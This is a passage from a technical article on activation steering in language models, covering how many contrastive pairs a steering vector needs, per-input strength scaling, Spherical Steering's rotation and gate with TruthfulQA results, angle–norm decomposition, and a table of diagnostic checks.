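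### More pairs, cleaner pairs and more vectors

Collecting more pairs helps only if noise is the problem. The cosine between a mean of *n* unit differences and the population's mean direction is about

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n)

At ρ = 0.05, the vector is about 52 degrees off with 250 pairs and 32 degrees off with 1,000. At ρ = 0.5, 250 pairs are enough. Joad and colleagues reran their steering in Gemma with up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32, and no refusal or over-refusal rate changed by more than four percentage points.

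Adding more pairs doesn't reduce an unwanted difference that the pairs share. If 60% of the examples with the behavior are about medicine, but only 40% of those without it are, the steering vector contains a fifth of the medicine direction. Balancing the topics removes this component. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a good check for this contamination, which is to plant a known topic direction in the data and measure its cosine with the resulting steering vector.

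That method is also meant to remove noise from the vector directly. It finds a few directions that distinguish the target concept from others and projects the target's average displacement onto the subspace they span. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting random noise onto 20 fixed dimensions keeps only 7% of its length. The projection also discards any part of the behavior outside the subspace. The result is still one vector that pushes every input the same way, so it does not help with opposite clusters or a circle. For those, the direction of the push has to depend on the input, as it does in Curveball Steering.

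For separate clusters, *IDEEA* chooses one of its cluster-to-cluster vectors for each token. This improves on a single average vector only if the choice is accurate enough. With four perpendicular clusters, the average vector always provides half of the intended push. A separate vector provides all of it if the chosen cluster is right and none if it is wrong, so the choice must be right more than half the time to do better on average. With opposite clusters split 75 to 25, it must be right more than 75% of the time, because a wrong choice pushes in the opposite direction.

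Each separate vector is also estimated from less data. If each of four clusters has a mean resultant length of 0.3, a vector estimated from 62 pairs is about 22 degrees off its cluster's true direction, compared with 11 degrees for a vector estimated from 250 pairs.

### Changing the strength for each input

Other methods keep one direction but vary the steering strength. According to the overview in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a method called MERA scales the steering strength with an activation's distance from the boundary between the two classes. AlphaSteer, a method for steering refusal, instead learns a transformation of the activation. Its parameter count grows with *d*², where *d* is the activation's dimension. For *d* = 4,096, *d*² is about 17 million, so AlphaSteer can easily overfit a small dataset.

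*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies two factors to set the strength of the steering push. The first weakens the push when an activation already points toward the desired behavior, and a concentration parameter κ controls how sharply. The second measures how well the training examples cover the input. The method compares the input's score with those of a reference set, starts to reduce the push when the score is unusually high, and stops steering when it exceeds every reference score. Without the second factor, an unfamiliar input could get a strong push merely because it points the wrong way.

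These methods could reduce unnecessary steering, but a positive multiplier can't repair a direction that is wrong for an input.

### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, use the von Mises–Fisher formula to set the strength, and they rotate activations instead of adding a vector. They start from the usual mean difference, scaled to a unit vector μ. At each token, the method takes the activation *h* and does the following:

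1. Divide *h* by its length to get ĥ, and compute the cosine s = μ·ĥ and the angle θ = arccos(s).
2. Use *s* to choose a number *t* between 0 and 1.
3. Rotate ĥ a fraction *t* of the way toward μ:

   ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ
4. Multiply by the original length of *h*.

For example, when *t* = 0.5, an activation at 90 degrees from μ ends up at 45 degrees. Addition could reach the same angle but would make the activation 41% longer.

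Step 2 is the confidence gate. It treats μ and −μ as the centers of two von Mises–Fisher distributions with the same κ, for truthful and untruthful activations. The probability of the untruthful one minus the probability of the truthful one is

δ = (e^(−κs) − e^(κs)) / (e^(−κs) + e^(κs)) = −tanh(κs)

The gate leaves the activation unchanged if δ is at most a threshold β. If δ is above β, *t* = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), where α sets the maximum rotation.

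You et al. show that this gate amounts to a threshold on one cosine, *s*. With κ = 20, the value they suggest, and β = 0.3, steering begins when *s* falls below −0.0155, which corresponds to an angle above 90.9 degrees. This threshold is about one standard deviation below the mean cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. They fix κ instead of estimating it, and a real von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ = 20 in that many dimensions would be almost uniform. The gate therefore uses the distribution's formula but doesn't test whether activations follow the distribution or form one cluster.

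The gate also applies to raw activations, which often share a large common component. If that component has a cosine of −0.1 with μ, nearly every activation will trigger the gate, and if the cosine is 0.1, almost none will. Tuning β can partly compensate for this.

Even so, the method did well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table compares it with adding the mean difference, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The multiple-choice column gives the percentage of questions where the model assigned a higher probability to the best correct answer than to any wrong one. The score for written answers is the share that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative.

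| Method | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, written | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.2 | 35.9 | 74.4 |
| Adding the mean difference | 36.0 | 49.7 | 40.2 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 77.8 |

The gains were much smaller on tests of general knowledge. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, Llama's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 62.1%.

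Too much rotation made most answers uninformative. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, raising α from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of truthful answers from 59% to 97% but reduced the share of informative ones from 92% to 12%. The model could avoid false statements by giving answers that contained little information.

Without the gate, Qwen's written answers deteriorated sharply once α exceeded 0.6, but with it they stayed stable up to 1.0. You et al. conclude that selective steering is crucial. But the gate also reduces total steering, because it skips some tokens and rotates others less. Comparing the two versions at the same average rotation would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

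### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two effects. They write an activation *x* of length *r* as

x = r(cs + √(1 − c²) v)

where *s* is now the unit steering direction, *c* is the cosine between *x* and *s*, and *v* is the unit vector for the rest of the activation. They compare six steering rules, where γ is a target for the final cosine:

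| Rule | Steered activation | Keeps the length? | Same final cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + αs | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | r(x + αs)/‖x + αs‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | x + αs, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | x turned toward s by Δθ | Yes | No |
| Rotation with scaling | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

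Matched addition adds α*s* to each activation, where *s* is a unit vector and α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c). Here r is the activation's length, c is its initial cosine with *s*, and γ is the target cosine. Ordinary addition uses the same α for every activation, so its effect on the angle depends on the activation. For two activations perpendicular to *s*, with lengths 10 and 20, adding 5*s* gives final cosines of 0.45 and 0.24.

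Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models to test whether these concepts are encoded in the direction or the length of activations. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 scored within one percentage point of probes trained on the original activations, while probes that saw only the length scored near chance, at 45–58%. In most of the models, lengths varied by only 6–9% at the layer they used, so rescaling changed little. The result also held in Gemma 2 9B, which is a better test because its lengths varied by about 53%.

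These are lengths of activations, not of activation differences, so the result doesn't conflict with Braun's finding that behaviors with longer differences were easier to steer. The result supports using cosines to study such concepts.

Length still affected how well the models performed after steering. The table compares rotation to a target at the original length with the same rotation at 1.2 times that length. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a ratio of 1 means no damage. The task columns give the average gain in percentage points over the unsteered model.

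| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 1.2 times | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, extra length cut the perplexity ratio by almost half, to 83.5, without reducing the task gain, but the model had still largely broken down. A target of 0.3 gave a larger gain with far less damage, so choosing a moderate angle matters much more than adjusting the length.

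Matched addition was also more stable than rotation at large angles, although both give the same direction. Addition leaves the rest of the activation intact, so the result is longer. For an activation initially at right angles to *s*, reaching γ = 0.7 makes it 1.4 times as long. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information.

A simpler explanation may be that extra length protects the model from the abnormal outputs that later layers produce after a large rotation. Most of these models normalize an activation before each layer processes it, so its length does not affect the layer's input. The layer then adds its output to the activation, and that output has less effect when the activation is longer. Length does not explain everything, however, because rescaling ordinary addition to the original length made little difference.

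The rotation rule in this study turns each activation to a fixed cosine, while Spherical Steering turns it by a fraction of its angle. Both use one direction for all inputs, so they can control how far an activation moves but can't handle a behavior whose differences point in several directions.

### Responses to each result

In the table, "experiments" means researchers have observed the combination in language models. "Reasoning" means the advice follows from the geometry but still needs a direct test on steering data.

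| Result | Likely causes | Next check | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common direction | Pairs that miss the behavior, opposite directions that cancel, a circle, or a signal too weak for the sample | Look at the pairwise cosines, run a Bingham test, and try new pairs or another layer | Don't steer with the mean; rewrite the pairs first | Reasoning |
| Several clusters | Answer letters, templates, swapped labels, or different forms of the behavior | Compare the mean directions of known groups and read examples from each cluster | Correct the data; use separate vectors only if the method can choose among them accurately | Reasoning |
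| Continuous spread | A quantity that follows a curve, or noise that is larger in some directions | Subtract the mean, find the main axes of variation, and look for gaps along them | Let the direction of the push depend on the input, and compare it with the mean vector | Experiments for weekdays, reasoning for most behaviors |
| Passes, but steering fails | A shared contrast unrelated to the behavior, different effects on different inputs, or a badly chosen strength | Steer held-out prompts, compare with random vectors of equal length, and record the final cosines | Clean the pairs, set the strength by angle, and skip unfamiliar inputs; otherwise use another method | Experiments show the variation between inputs; the causes are uncertain |
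| Fails, but steering works | Directions that share a component, or different directions with the same effect on the output | Measure side effects and style as well as success | Keep the vector, but don't claim that the behavior has one direction | Experiments on refusal by Joad and colleagues |
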